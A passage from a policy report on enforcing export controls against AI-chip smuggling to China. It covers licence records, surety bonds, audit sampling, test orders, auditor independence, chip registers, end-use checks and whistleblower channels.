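The bill has a good chance of becoming law because it is part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In July, Sen. Banks's office reported that the Senate's version would include it, along with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chip-making equipment (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). All three were in the text that negotiators released on 8 December (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). The text was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day and then to both chambers for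 a final vote (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). The President would still have to sign it, and the Commerce Department would have to write the detailed rules before sellers had to do anything new.

### What the China licences reveal about mandatory checks

Sales to China provide rare data on what happens when companies need permission to export. On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000, about 26 percent. Some of the remaining applications may have been pending rather than refused.

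Two of the committee's findings complicate the case for mandatory checks. BIS approved sales to companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, including 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The committee also says that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to help with its sales to Chinese companies.

The approvals do not necessarily show that BIS's checks failed. The Pentagon listed some buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Exporting to a listed company is also not in itself illegal. If officials knew who Tencent was and approved the sale anyway, they made a debatable policy choice, but their checks did not fail.

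The finding about possible fronts is more relevant to this question. If the committee is right, Nvidia's voluntary screening let through intermediaries it should have stopped, and the licence process at least gave officials their names. However, the committee's announcement describes requests, not approvals, and it calls the intermediaries only "possible" fronts. The committee had also advanced all three chip bills, so it had a reason to present the records in the worst light.

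Nobody can yet tell from these records whether mandatory checks reduce diversion. They cover December 2025 to May 2026, so some approvals may have come before the January conditions took effect. The entries are also marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and nobody can have diverted chips that have not arrived. A fair test would follow the licensed chips for a year or two after delivery and compare the number that went missing with the number missing from similar unlicensed sales.

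The records show one clear advantage of licensing. BIS received the names of buyers and intermediaries before any chips moved, and Congress could later examine BIS's decisions. When a seller shipped servers to Malaysia in 2025 without needing a licence, the only record of why it trusted the buyer was in its own files.

### Partnership, bonds, approved buyers or minimum checks

Huang told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government need to work in partnership, and he committed Nvidia to sharing information. Sharing can help, as it did in 2024, when BIS's customs data led four American chip makers to risky companies in their supply chains. The government has information that sellers don't, and a seller can act on a tip within hours, whereas adding a company to the Entity List can take months. But a partnership does little about a seller that would rather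 not know about smuggling. BIS can warn such a seller, but will receive little information in return unless the seller has a duty to investigate.

A second approach is to make buyers put money at risk. With a surety bond, the buyer pays a premium to an insurer, which promises to pay the government a fixed sum if the buyer can't account for the chips. The United States already requires importers to post bonds guaranteeing that they pay customs duties. None of the five legal routes above uses a surety bond for AI chips.

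A bond would make an insurer pay when a shell company has no money for a fine, which would also give the insurer its own reason to investigate the buyer. The less often missing chips are discovered, the larger the bond would have to be. In the earlier resale example, the smuggler makes a profit of $1.3 million per rack. The bond would therefore have to exceed $5.2 million per rack if inspectors caught one smuggler in four ($1.3 million ÷ 0.25), or about $1.6 million if they caught four in five ($1.3 million ÷ 0.8).

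At a premium of 2 percent a year, the $5.2 million bond would cost an honest buyer $104,000 annually, about 7 percent of the rack's $1.5 million price. The $1.6 million bond would cost about $33,000, or roughly 2 percent. Bonds are therefore affordable only alongside reliable inspections. They would still be hardest on start-ups, since an insurer may want collateral from a company with no track record. The contract would also have to specify what happens after a fire or theft and who decides whether chips are missing.

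Another proposal is to let sellers supply only buyers that the government or the chip maker has approved. Validated end-user status, now optional, could become mandatory, and Nvidia's shortened list of Asian customers is already a private version of this approach. Sellers usually check only that a buyer is not on a list of prohibited parties, and a new shell company can pass that check. Requiring approval, however, would give officials or Nvidia a great deal of power over who can enter the cloud business.

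American drug law shows the risk of relying on approval alone. Distributors can supply controlled medicines only to buyers registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration, and they must also report suspicious orders. Distributors nevertheless shipped enormous quantities of opioids to registered pharmacies. McKesson, one of the largest distributors, agreed in 2017 to pay $150 million to settle allegations that included failing to report suspicious orders. Similarly, an approved neocloud could resell its chips if nobody monitored its orders.

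The remaining option is to require a minimum set of checks from every company that sells controlled chips. This would keep careful sellers from losing orders to careless ones, and it would cover the small resellers that public pressure misses. The usual objection is that companies would do only what the rule listed. A fixed list would also be hard to write, because Morrison Foerster advises that no single measure is enough in every case and that leaving one out does not necessarily make a seller's checks inadequate. A sensible minimum would therefore specify what a seller must establish, such as who will run the chips and whether the chips are still in place six months later, and let the seller choose how.

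Based on incentives alone, the case for a legal duty is strongest for checks after delivery and for sellers far down the supply chain. Nvidia has reasons to screen its buyers carefully while demand is high, but fewer reasons to locate servers it has already sold. A reseller with one customer has almost no reason to locate the servers it has sold.

BIS would need more staff to enforce a new duty. Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23 percent for the 2026 financial year, with several million dollars set aside for semiconductor enforcement, and the Senate has passed a bill to reward whistleblowers (Sen. Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026)). A company under a legal duty can still write a good policy and ignore it, so BIS would also need a way to check whether companies follow their policies.

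## How could a regulator check a company's plans, records and audits?

Grunewald and Fist want Nvidia and other exporters to write detailed due diligence plans and share them in confidence with BIS, other officials and congressional committees. BIS would periodically verify that companies were carrying out the plans and, "if necessary", check records of past KYC evaluations. Grunewald and Fist think BIS could probably do this without extra funding.

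They do not specify what BIS could do if a company refused to write a plan, how often BIS would check, what would count as following the plan, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The measures would also be voluntary, so a company could comply fully with a plan that commits it to very little.

### What BIS can already demand

BIS can already read most KYC files under existing law. *Part 762*, the recordkeeping section of the EAR, requires companies to keep records of their exports and known reexports, including contracts, correspondence, notes and financial records, for five years, and officials can inspect and copy them. If a company in the United States won't cooperate, BIS can issue a subpoena and the Commerce Department can ask a court to enforce it. Companies abroad that have to keep these records must also produce them on request, though this is harder to enforce. Once an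 agency asks for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without that agency's written permission.

The main weakness is that the rules mostly cover records a company happens to make or receive. From the records, an examiner can't tell a seller that called a customer's landlord but wrote nothing down from one that never called. Some potentially useful documents are also exempt, such as purchase order review forms, sales summaries and notes on a customer's credit status. A seller generally doesn't have to keep a record of an initial enquiry it turned down, unless a "reasonably prudent exporter" would have thought the deal likely to lead to a violation. An examiner may therefore see little evidence of the doubtful customers a seller refused.

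BIS could fix much of this with a short amendment. Part 762 explicitly covers the serial numbers of exported firearms but has no similar line for AI chips. It also lists the foundry rule's vetting form for chip designers. A similar form for large server orders could record the chips' serial numbers and, for each check, the date, the source of the information and the employee who did it.

### Turning promises into tests

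Huang told senators that Nvidia's export control team works hard to "evaluate potential sales, conduct due diligence, and identify red flags". An examiner could never show that Nvidia had failed to do this, because almost any activity would count. A more useful promise would be that, before Nvidia ships more than 64 chips to a new customer, the data centre's operator will confirm the installation in writing and Nvidia will keep the reply. An examiner could check this by looking for the reply in Nvidia's files.

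Companies have a legal reason to prefer vague promises. Knowingly making a false statement to federal officials is a crime, so a specific promise carries a risk that a general one does not. BIS could reduce this problem by giving every seller the same template, with questions that require a number, a deadline or a named document.

The table shows how an examiner might test common compliance-plus measures.

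| The company's claim | Record it should leave | Test | What a pass would not prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| We scan for smuggling | Dated log of searches, results and follow-up | Find several real advertisements independently and look for them in the log | That the scan finds smugglers who don't advertise |
| We verify addresses | Registry file and the landlord's reply | Order a new registry file and call the landlord | That the chips stayed there |
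| We ban resale | Signed contracts and a list of known breaches | Read randomly chosen contracts and ask what happened after each breach | That buyers obey the ban |
| We ask how customers will use the chips | Completed forms and follow-up questions | Compare the answers with the site's power supply and the buyer's accounts | That the buyer told the truth |
| We audit distributors | Stock counts, serial numbers and customers' replies | Repeat one audit from the original shipping records | That the named customers kept the servers |
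| Staff can report smuggling anonymously | Case log with dates and outcomes | Submit a test report and time the response | That frightened employees will use it |
| We check chips after delivery | Visit reports and chips' last known locations | Pick serial numbers at random and ask for the latest evidence on each | Who is using the chips |
| Compliance staff can stop a sale | List of holds and who released them | Trace what happened after every release | That nobody placed the order under another name |

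A regulator can expose a false statement with a single request for evidence. The Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which had pleaded guilty to illegally exporting American technology to Iran, told BIS in 2016 and 2017 that it had disciplined or would discipline the employees responsible. When BIS followed up in early 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent most of them letters of reprimand and had paid nearly all of them their full bonuses. BIS then cut the company off from American suppliers, and ZTE had to stop its main operations until it reached a new settlement. BIS could check ZTE's statements against payroll records and copies of the letters, without investigating a smuggling network.

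An examiner could test Nvidia's new compliance structure in a similar way, by asking for a list of every sale the compliance chief has blocked and what happened afterwards. If the chief has blocked no sales in a year of thousands of orders, the examiner should find out whether the sales team can overrule the chief.

### How many files should an examiner read?

A large seller may have thousands of customer files, and an examiner can learn a lot from a random sample. If a share *p* of the files is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files contain no faults is:

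chance of finding no faults = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose 5 percent of the files lack a required address check. The chance that 59 randomly chosen files all have the check is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 percent. An examiner who reads 59 files and finds none without it can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all the files lack it. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1 percent lack it takes 299 files without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5 percent. Dividing 3 by the share of faulty files the examiner wants to rule out gives the approximate number of files to read.

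If one of the 59 files is faulty, the examiner can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 8 percent of all files are faulty. To support the 5 percent claim while allowing for one faulty file, the examiner would need to plan from the start to check 93 files.

Small companies need only modestly smaller samples. If a reseller has 100 files, the examiner needs to read 45 of them to be 95 percent confident that fewer than five are faulty.

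A random sample of orders can also miss the most important one. If a seller has 2,000 orders and one accounts for half its exported chips, a sample of 59 has only a 3 percent chance of including that order. The examiner should read the file on every very large order and sample the rest. The examiner could instead pick chips at random by serial number and read the order file for each, which makes an order for 2,400 chips 300 times as likely to come up as an order for eight.

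These calculations are invalid if the company chooses the files. A seller with 1,000 files, 200 of them faulty, can easily supply 59 good ones. The examiner therefore needs a full list of sales from somewhere other than the compliance team, has to draw the sample, and should get the files before anyone can improve them. BIS now has the beginnings of such a list for the five countries it added to the licence requirement in November 2026. It receives the licence applications, and Morrison Foerster notes that exporters have to report sales that use the exemption for American-headquartered buyers.

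Part 762 can also help the examiner detect backdating. A company that keeps electronic copies instead of original documents needs a system that preserves the first version and records every change, who made it and when. If staff added 40 landlord confirmations the night before the inspection, the system should show this.

The formula assumes that the examiner recognises every faulty file. If the examiner spots only half of them, ruling out a 5 percent fault rate takes 119 clean files instead of 59. If the examiner spots one in ten, it takes 598. If the false files are so convincing that the examiner never spots one, a larger sample doesn't help.

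The Super Micro case is an example of this last problem. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors had seen non-working dummies. An examiner who read the file later would have found a recent inspection and an exact count.

### Repeating the checks and placing test orders

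In re-performance, an examiner repeats a company's check using the original sources and compares the results. To repeat an address check, for example, the examiner calls the landlord instead of relying on the seller's note of a call. This can reveal forged documents that look normal in the file and calls that employees recorded but never made.

If repeating the checks takes two days per file, one examiner would need 118 working days, or about half a year, to do all 59 files. BIS could instead read all 59 quickly and repeat the checks on only 15, including the largest orders and some chosen at random. It would then have much weaker statistical evidence about forged files than about missing documents, so it should report the two results separately.

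Re-performance is also less reliable when circumstances have changed since the sale. A landlord may say that the tenant left a year ago, which doesn't show that the original check was wrong. A buyer that took part in the scheme can lie to the examiner as it lied to the seller.

A test order shows how sales staff behave when they don't know anyone is watching. Suppose BIS registers a small company in Malaysia, gives it a virtual office and has it ask a reseller for ten servers. The company won't say where the servers will be installed. The reseller passes if it asks for the address and stops the order when it gets no answer. If the reseller accepts the order, BIS cancels it before paying.

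BIS should also place test orders as a buyer who appears legitimate, because a reseller that refuses every unfamiliar customer would pass a test that used only suspicious orders. Sending matching orders under Chinese and non-Chinese names could show whether the reseller treats customers differently because of their ethnicity.

Investigators have tried similar tests elsewhere. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported that its staff had used a bogus company and false identities to buy a dozen sensitive military and dual-use items from American sellers. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies for clients. They found that 48 percent of the replies did not ask for proper identification,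 although international standards required it. A regulator that read only the firms' policies would probably have got a much better impression of their compliance.

Test orders work best for small sales, because a regulator posing as a buyer of 2,400 chips would have to meet the seller's engineers, show a data centre and arrange finance, and few regulators could keep up that pretence. Regulators can also run only a limited number of tests. If a reseller stops ten out of ten suspicious test orders, BIS can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the reseller would accept fewer than 26 percent of similar orders. But a single accepted order would justify a full examination.

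### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

BIS could leave much of this work to private auditors, who already have offices in the countries where chips go missing. But an auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract may avoid finding problems.

A field experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat tested this directly. Plants there had to get a private auditor to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, compared this arrangement with a reformed one over two years. They worked with 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system, which made four changes:

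1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer pick a lenient one.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

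The experiment is strong evidence that the old payment system produced false reports and that the four changes together greatly reduced them. It is much harder to tell how much each change contributed, because the plants got all four together. So BIS would be taking a risk if it copied only the central fund and left out the repeat measurements.

Auditors of AI chip companies probably face similar incentives, because a chip maker or distributor that hires its own auditor has the same power over it as a factory in Gujarat had over its auditor. Auditors can also have personal ties to buyers. EconoTimes reported that the Super Micro indictment alleges one auditor was away during the August 2025 count, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia.

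Other parts transfer less well. Duflo and colleagues mainly had to stop auditors from writing down numbers they knew were false. Smugglers can fool an honest auditor with dummy servers, or with real ones that they remove the next day. The number of servers may also change for legitimate reasons before a second auditor arrives a month later, whereas a plant's emissions are easier to measure again. The state regulator also had authority over the plants, but BIS has little direct power over a Malaysian data centre. It would have to act through the American seller, which could make the audit a condition of sale.

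In a version for AI chips, exporters might pay $10 for each chip they sell abroad, which would add 0.02 percent to the price of a $50,000 chip. A million chips would raise $10 million, enough for 1,000 site audits at $10,000 each. BIS would approve the auditing firms, assign them at random and pay them from the fund. It could have a different firm repeat one audit in five at short notice, and drop firms whose counts were repeatedly wrong. BIS may need permission from Congress to collect and spend this money.

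BIS has already used part of this model. Under its 2018 settlement, ZTE had to pay for a team of compliance coordinators for ten years, but BIS selected the team, which answered to BIS. The H200 rule is less strict. It bars testing laboratories from having a financial stake in the sale, but the law firm Finnegan describes the testing as something the exporter has to verify, which suggests that the exporter finds and pays the laboratory. A laboratory with no shares in Nvidia could therefore still have a reason to favor the company, to get more testing work.

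### What bank supervision can teach

American banks must look for money laundering among their customers, much as chip sellers must look for smuggling. The government checks the banks' work in three connected ways.

Each bank must have someone independent test its anti-money-laundering programme. The tester can be an outside firm or the bank's own audit department, but not the staff who run the programme. Government examiners then visit, typically every 12 to 18 months. They read the independent test, decide how far they can rely on it and examine some transactions themselves. If they find a serious problem that the tester missed, that is evidence of weaknesses in both the bank's checks and the independent test.

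Banks also have to file confidential reports about suspicious transactions. The law protects a bank from customer lawsuits over these reports and forbids it to tell the customer about them. Examiners can compare the reports with the bank's internal alerts and ask why staff dismissed some alerts. Because all banks report to the same agency, investigators can spot a customer who moves from one bank to another.

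Chip sellers have no equivalent general duty to report customers they turn away. If they had one, Super Micro could have reported the hold it placed on Megaspeed to BIS months before Nvidia stopped supplying the company. BIS could then have asked Nvidia about Megaspeed and warned other sellers to look carefully at orders from Megaspeed's associates.

However, the banking system has failed badly several times. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges that included conspiracy to commit money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. The Justice Department found that the bank had left 92 percent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The bank's internal auditors and its regulators had repeatedly raised concerns about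 the monitoring, but managers held spending on it nearly flat.

Examiners can find problems and still do too little about them, as happened at HSBC. A 2012 inquiry by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that bank examiners had recorded more than 80 anti-money-laundering problems at HSBC's American arm in about five years, but their agency took no formal enforcement action until 2010. The bank later paid $1.9 billion to settle charges that included letting Mexican drug cartels launder money.

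In both cases, someone found the weakness, but the regulators needed rules that forced a response, such as a deadline to fix each problem and an automatic penalty if the bank missed it. BIS could give a chip seller 60 days to correct a serious fault, then require a licence for every large order until an examiner confirmed the fix. Penalties should be much milder for a faulty filing system than for a false statement or hidden evidence of diversion.

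Banking also shows how reporting can turn into box-ticking. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year. A bank risks a penalty for failing to report but faces little consequence for an unnecessary report, so its staff have a strong incentive to file when in doubt. BIS has far fewer people to read such reports. It could limit the reporting duty to orders that a seller stops because of a specific diversion concern, and to chips that a customer cannot account for.

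If examiners always look for the same six documents in a company's know-your-customer (KYC) files, companies will become very good at collecting those documents. Examiners can weaken this incentive by changing the tests from year to year and asking employees to explain individual decisions. For example, an examiner could pick an approved order for 300 servers and ask the employee who approved it why the buyer needed that many. The answer would help show whether the employee investigated the buyer or only collected signatures.

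Bank regulators supervise thousands of banks, whereas BIS could cover most AI chips by examining Nvidia, AMD and a few dozen large server makers and distributors. It could examine each of them every year and sample the smaller resellers. But a bank has records of the money passing through its accounts, while a chip seller may have no record of a server after it leaves the warehouse, so even a perfect examination of the seller's files might not show where the server went.

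### Keeping the plans confidential

A company's plan would be useful to smugglers. If it stated that the landlord check started at 64 chips, a smuggler could order 56 to avoid it. The plan might also contain customer names and prices, which competitors would like to see. BIS could publish overall results, such as how many files it read and how many were faulty, while keeping thresholds secret. Its examiners could read customer lists at the company's office instead of taking copies.

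The Export Control Reform Act protects licence applications and evidence from investigations against public release in most circumstances. It less clearly covers a voluntary plan, so BIS might have to rely on freedom of information law's general exemption for confidential business information. Congress could remove the doubt by adding due diligence plans to the protected categories.

Sharing the plans with congressional committees also creates a risk that companies will write short plans because they expect them to be published. Under the same Act, a committee can publish confidential export information if its members decide that keeping it secret would be contrary to the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's release of chip licence records in November 2026 showed companies that this can happen.

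But there is also good reason to involve Congress, because BIS itself may come under pressure. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a source's claim that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) summarises a *New York Times* report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. The department maintains that it acted "strictly by the book". These are allegations, and a company under investigation can have legitimate reasons to contact officials, but they show why an examiner, like an auditor, needs some protection from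 an influential company.

A fixed schedule would keep officials from quietly postponing the examination of a well-connected seller. BIS could also require senior officials to give written reasons whenever they close a case against the examiners' advice, and could send those reasons to the Commerce Department's inspector general.

At Huang's hearing on 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He also said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matters before the committee (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Yearly examination results would let senators act before a scandal. BIS could make the results harder to hide by sending them, with customers' names removed, to the committee's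 chairman and its senior member from the other party on the same day.

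## How could a regulator test a company's claims against outside information?

Even a seller's complete files can't show where the chips are, because much of the information came from the buyer and little of it concerns what happened after delivery. BIS therefore needs information that neither the seller nor the buyer controls. It could get this from a chip register, visits by its own officers, location reports from the chips, and employees of the companies involved.

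### A register of who has which chips

Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify BIS when large numbers of AI servers move or change hands. They drafted a rule for this, based on BIS's existing reporting requirement for thermal imaging cameras. It would cover transfers of more than 100 items classified under 4A090, the category for computers that contain the most advanced AI chips, within any three months, if a foreign company or location is involved. The previous owner would have to send BIS a report by the end of the following month, with these details for each item:

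- its serial number, which the draft defines as the most tamper-resistant identifier that someone can inspect on the device
- its product name and export classification
- whether the owner has declared it lost
- the new owner's name, address and telephone number
- the same details for whoever owns or operates the site
- the dates on which the transfer should begin and end

Moving a server between two buildings of the same company counts as a change of location. A lease doesn't count as a change of ownership, but moving the leased server would still be reportable.

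The register can help even though a smuggler won't report sending servers to China. Suppose a distributor sells 150 servers to a reseller in Kuala Lumpur and reports the sale. If the reseller secretly sends them to Shenzhen, the register still lists the reseller as the owner, and BIS can ask to see the servers. If one later appears in an online advertisement with a readable serial number, BIS can immediately look up its last reported owner. When investigators asked AMD about its chips in Russia, each answer took months.

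The threshold of 100 items seems too high. An item can be an eight-chip server, so a company could transfer 100 servers, containing 800 chips, every three months without reporting anything. At $250,000 per server, that is $25 million of hardware each quarter. Each shipment C4ADS traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia was worth about as much as one server, so few if any would have reached the threshold. The draft also leaves out chips sold separately under 3A090. BIS could include these and lower the threshold to, say, 64 chips.

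Grunewald and Fist think BIS could introduce the requirement without new legal powers or a larger budget. They may be right about the powers, but their claim about the budget is more doubtful. In December 2024, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that BIS's core computer systems dated from 2006, and confirmed that problems the think tank CSIS had found two years earlier still existed. BIS personnel had told CSIS that they spent about 80 percent of their time looking for data, often with Google searches and an old version of Excel. If exporters shipped a million chips a year and each changed hands three times, a register of individual chips would grow by 3 million lines a year, while an Excel sheet holds only about 1 million. A suitable database would be ordinary by commercial standards, but BIS would have to pay for it and protect it from hackers.

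### Reconciling one batch

Suppose a server maker sells 120 eight-chip servers to a neocloud in Johor, Malaysia, and BIS requires the buyer to confirm what it received and report every later move of the servers. This requirement goes further than Grunewald and Fist's draft. BIS could then compare the seller's ledger, the buyer's report and the serial numbers an officer reads at the site.

The totals look reassuring. The seller shipped 120 servers. The buyer reports receiving 118 and moving 10 of them to Kuala Lumpur, which leaves 108 in Johor, and the officer counts 108 there. But the serial numbers tell BIS much more:

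| Servers | Seller's ledger | Buyer's report | Visit to Johor | What BIS should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 | Shipped | In Johor | Found | Nothing |
| 3 | Shipped | In Johor, with a digit wrong in each serial number | Found | Correct the register |
| 10 | Shipped | Moved to Kuala Lumpur | Not there, as expected | Check the Kuala Lumpur site |
| 2 | Shipped | Not listed | Not found | Get the delivery and return records |
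| 12 | Shipped | In Johor | Not found, but 12 servers from another order are there | Investigate immediately |

The 12 substituted servers are the most serious mismatch, even though they brought the total to the right number. The innocent explanation is that the seller replaced 12 faulty servers under warranty and nobody updated the register. BIS should be able to confirm this from the seller's repair records within a day. If it can't, it should look up who owns the 12 substitutes. They may belong to another neocloud that lends its servers for inspections, in which case BIS should visit both companies on the same day.

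The two unlisted servers are less worrying, since a carrier may have damaged them or the buyer may have sent them back. But if this buyer is two servers short on each of 50 batches, 100 servers are missing. BIS can see this only if it keeps the results of earlier reconciliations.

After the Johor visit, BIS has located 96 of the 120 servers, or 80 percent. If the other 10 are in Kuala Lumpur, the figure rises to 88 percent, leaving 14 servers with 112 chips unaccounted for.

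The register should list the serial numbers of the chips as well as those on the server cases, because smugglers can move the case numbers to replica servers.

The comparison can still fail if someone at the seller is part of the scheme. An insider who deletes 12 servers from the ledger before BIS sees it can make all three records match. To catch this, BIS could compare the server maker's total sales and stock with the number of chips Nvidia supplied to it.

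### End-use checks by BIS officers

In an end-use check, a government officer visits a company that is due to receive American goods or should already have them. Before BIS approves a licence, the officer can check whether the buyer is genuine. After delivery, the officer can check whether the goods arrived and what the buyer did with them.

The Senate staff explain that BIS classifies each result in one of three ways. "Favorable" means the officer detected no violation. "Unfavorable" means BIS identified a violation or the company gave false information. "Unverified" means BIS could not tell whether there was a violation, perhaps because the officer couldn't find the company or the goods.

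After an unfavourable result, BIS puts the company on a watch list for licence applications and may add it to the Entity List. BIS also sends agents to the American exporter to find out what it knew. The agents could compare the officer's findings with the exporter's file on the buyer. If the file contains a recent address check but the officer found an empty office, the exporter has to explain the difference.

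BIS officers have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's cooperation, and some governments refuse or delay visits. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can begin to add the uninspected company to its Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. After another 60 days, BIS can begin to move it to the Entity List. This gives the company a strong reason to press its government to allow the visit.

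Grunewald and Fist write that Chinese law and an agreement with the United States reportedly limit BIS's investigations in China. Officers can't search Shenzhen for smuggled servers, but they can visit the Malaysian data centre where the servers are supposed to be. The limits are a bigger problem for the H200s BIS has approved for Chinese buyers, because those chips are supposed to be in China.

#### How many checks can BIS do?

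In December 2024, BIS had 11 export control officers in nine places: Germany, Finland, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, India, Singapore, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China. It also had an analyst in Canada. Each officer covered the surrounding area. BIS sent teams of two agents to countries outside those areas, but only every two or three years. A team typically did 25 to 30 quick checks in a week.

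BIS did 1,304 checks related to Russian diversion in its 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Only five were in Armenia and none were in Georgia, although four large American chip makers' combined exports to the two countries had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2022.

The Senate staff reported that about a quarter of all end-use checks were unfavourable or unverified. This doesn't mean a quarter of buyers divert their goods, since BIS tends to visit companies it already doubts, and "unverified" covers cases where it couldn't reach a conclusion. Favourable results can also be wrong. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro conspirators reused dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection.

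BIS's budget has since risen by 23 percent, from $191 million to about $235 million for the 2026 financial year, still well below the $313 million the White House had requested. The count of 11 officers predates this increase, so BIS may now have more people abroad.

Checking AI chips would not take an enormous number of additional staff. Suppose 200 data centres in Southeast Asia hold large quantities of controlled chips and BIS wants to visit each four times a year:

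- 200 sites × 4 visits = 800 visits
- 800 visits ÷ 5 visits per team each week = 160 team-weeks
- 160 team-weeks ÷ 46 working weeks = about 3.5 teams

This allows a full day for each site, because an officer doing five quick checks a day would not have time to read thousands of serial numbers and test the power supply. Four teams would need eight agents. Even at $500,000 a year each, including travel, they would cost $4 million a year, less than 2 percent of BIS's budget.

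BIS would have to choose some sites at random and others based on specific suspicions. Grunewald and Fist suggest that intelligence agencies could help with the second group by mapping smuggling networks and warning BIS of planned diversions. They propose a joint team of BIS staff and intelligence analysts, because existing coordination mainly concerns licence applications.

### Location reports and silent chips

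Under Nvidia's current system, Fleet Intelligence, chips report to Nvidia, which decides what to do when one stops reporting. BIS could collect these reports itself and find missing chips without relying on Nvidia. But foreign customers and their governments might strongly object to an American agency having a live map of their data centres. An independent organisation could hold the data instead, though someone would have to pay for it and customers would have to trust it.

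A simpler arrangement would leave the data with Nvidia but require it to tell BIS about chips it can't account for. One draft of the Chip Security Act, on the House Rules Committee's website for amendments, would have required licence holders to "promptly report" credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its specified location.

A company could argue that a server's silence alone is not "credible information", since a network fault may stop a server from reporting. The Commerce Department could avoid this argument by setting a fixed rule, such as requiring a company to report any server that has been silent for 14 days unless the company has documents that explain why.

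To test whether Nvidia follows up, BIS should start with a list of chips from the register or from shipping records. It shouldn't start with the chips in Fleet Intelligence, because a server whose owner never installed the software does not appear there at all. BIS could pick serial numbers at random and ask Nvidia when each chip last reported. For every silent chip, it would then ask for the follow-up record, which might look like this:

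1. The server last reports on 1 March.
2. An Nvidia employee sees the alert on 2 March and contacts the customer the next day.
3. The customer replies on 5 March that the server is being repaired.
4. Nvidia asks for the repair order and receives it on 8 March.
5. The server reports again on 20 March, with the same eight chip numbers.

If the record stops at step 3, Nvidia has only the customer's word. BIS should treat the server as missing until someone confirms where it is.

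BIS could also ask a cooperative data centre to disconnect, say, 20 servers without telling Nvidia, and then measure how long it takes someone at Nvidia to call. This would show what Nvidia's staff actually do with an alert.

Nvidia might edit the log after BIS asks for it. BIS could detect this if Nvidia sent it a cryptographic hash of the log every night. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. BIS can't read customers' data from the hash. If BIS later requests the log for 1 March, it can recalculate the hash and compare it with the one Nvidia sent that night. A match shows that nobody has changed the log since then, though the log may have been wrong to begin with.

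### Companies' anonymous reporting channels

Large smuggling schemes are hard to hide from everyone who works on them. Someone has to receive the servers, repack them, book the transport and record the payments. A warehouse worker might see colleagues moving serial numbers onto replicas, which an auditor could easily miss.

An anonymous reporting channel, one of the SIA's compliance-plus measures, lets such a person tell the company. A contractor typically runs a telephone line or website and gives each report a case number, which the company can use to ask further questions without learning the person's name.

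This offers less protection in a small office, where a manager may guess who made the report. The report can also reach someone involved in the scheme. One of the alleged leaders of the Super Micro conspiracy was a director and co-founder, so a channel that sent reports to senior managers might have warned him. Reports about executives should go to independent directors or an outside lawyer.

The channel also needs to be open to people outside the company. The warehouse worker may work for a logistics firm in Malaysia and never have heard of the American seller's hotline. The seller could require its distributors and large customers to display the contact details in local languages.

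The number of reports a company's hotline receives is a poor measure of whether it works. A company that receives none in a year may have no smuggling problem, or its employees may not trust the hotline. A regulator can learn more from insiders who contact it directly. BIS could ask them whether they had already told the company, then look for their reports in the company's log. It should request the whole log, because asking for one particular report could reveal who had made it.

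### Rewards for whistleblowers

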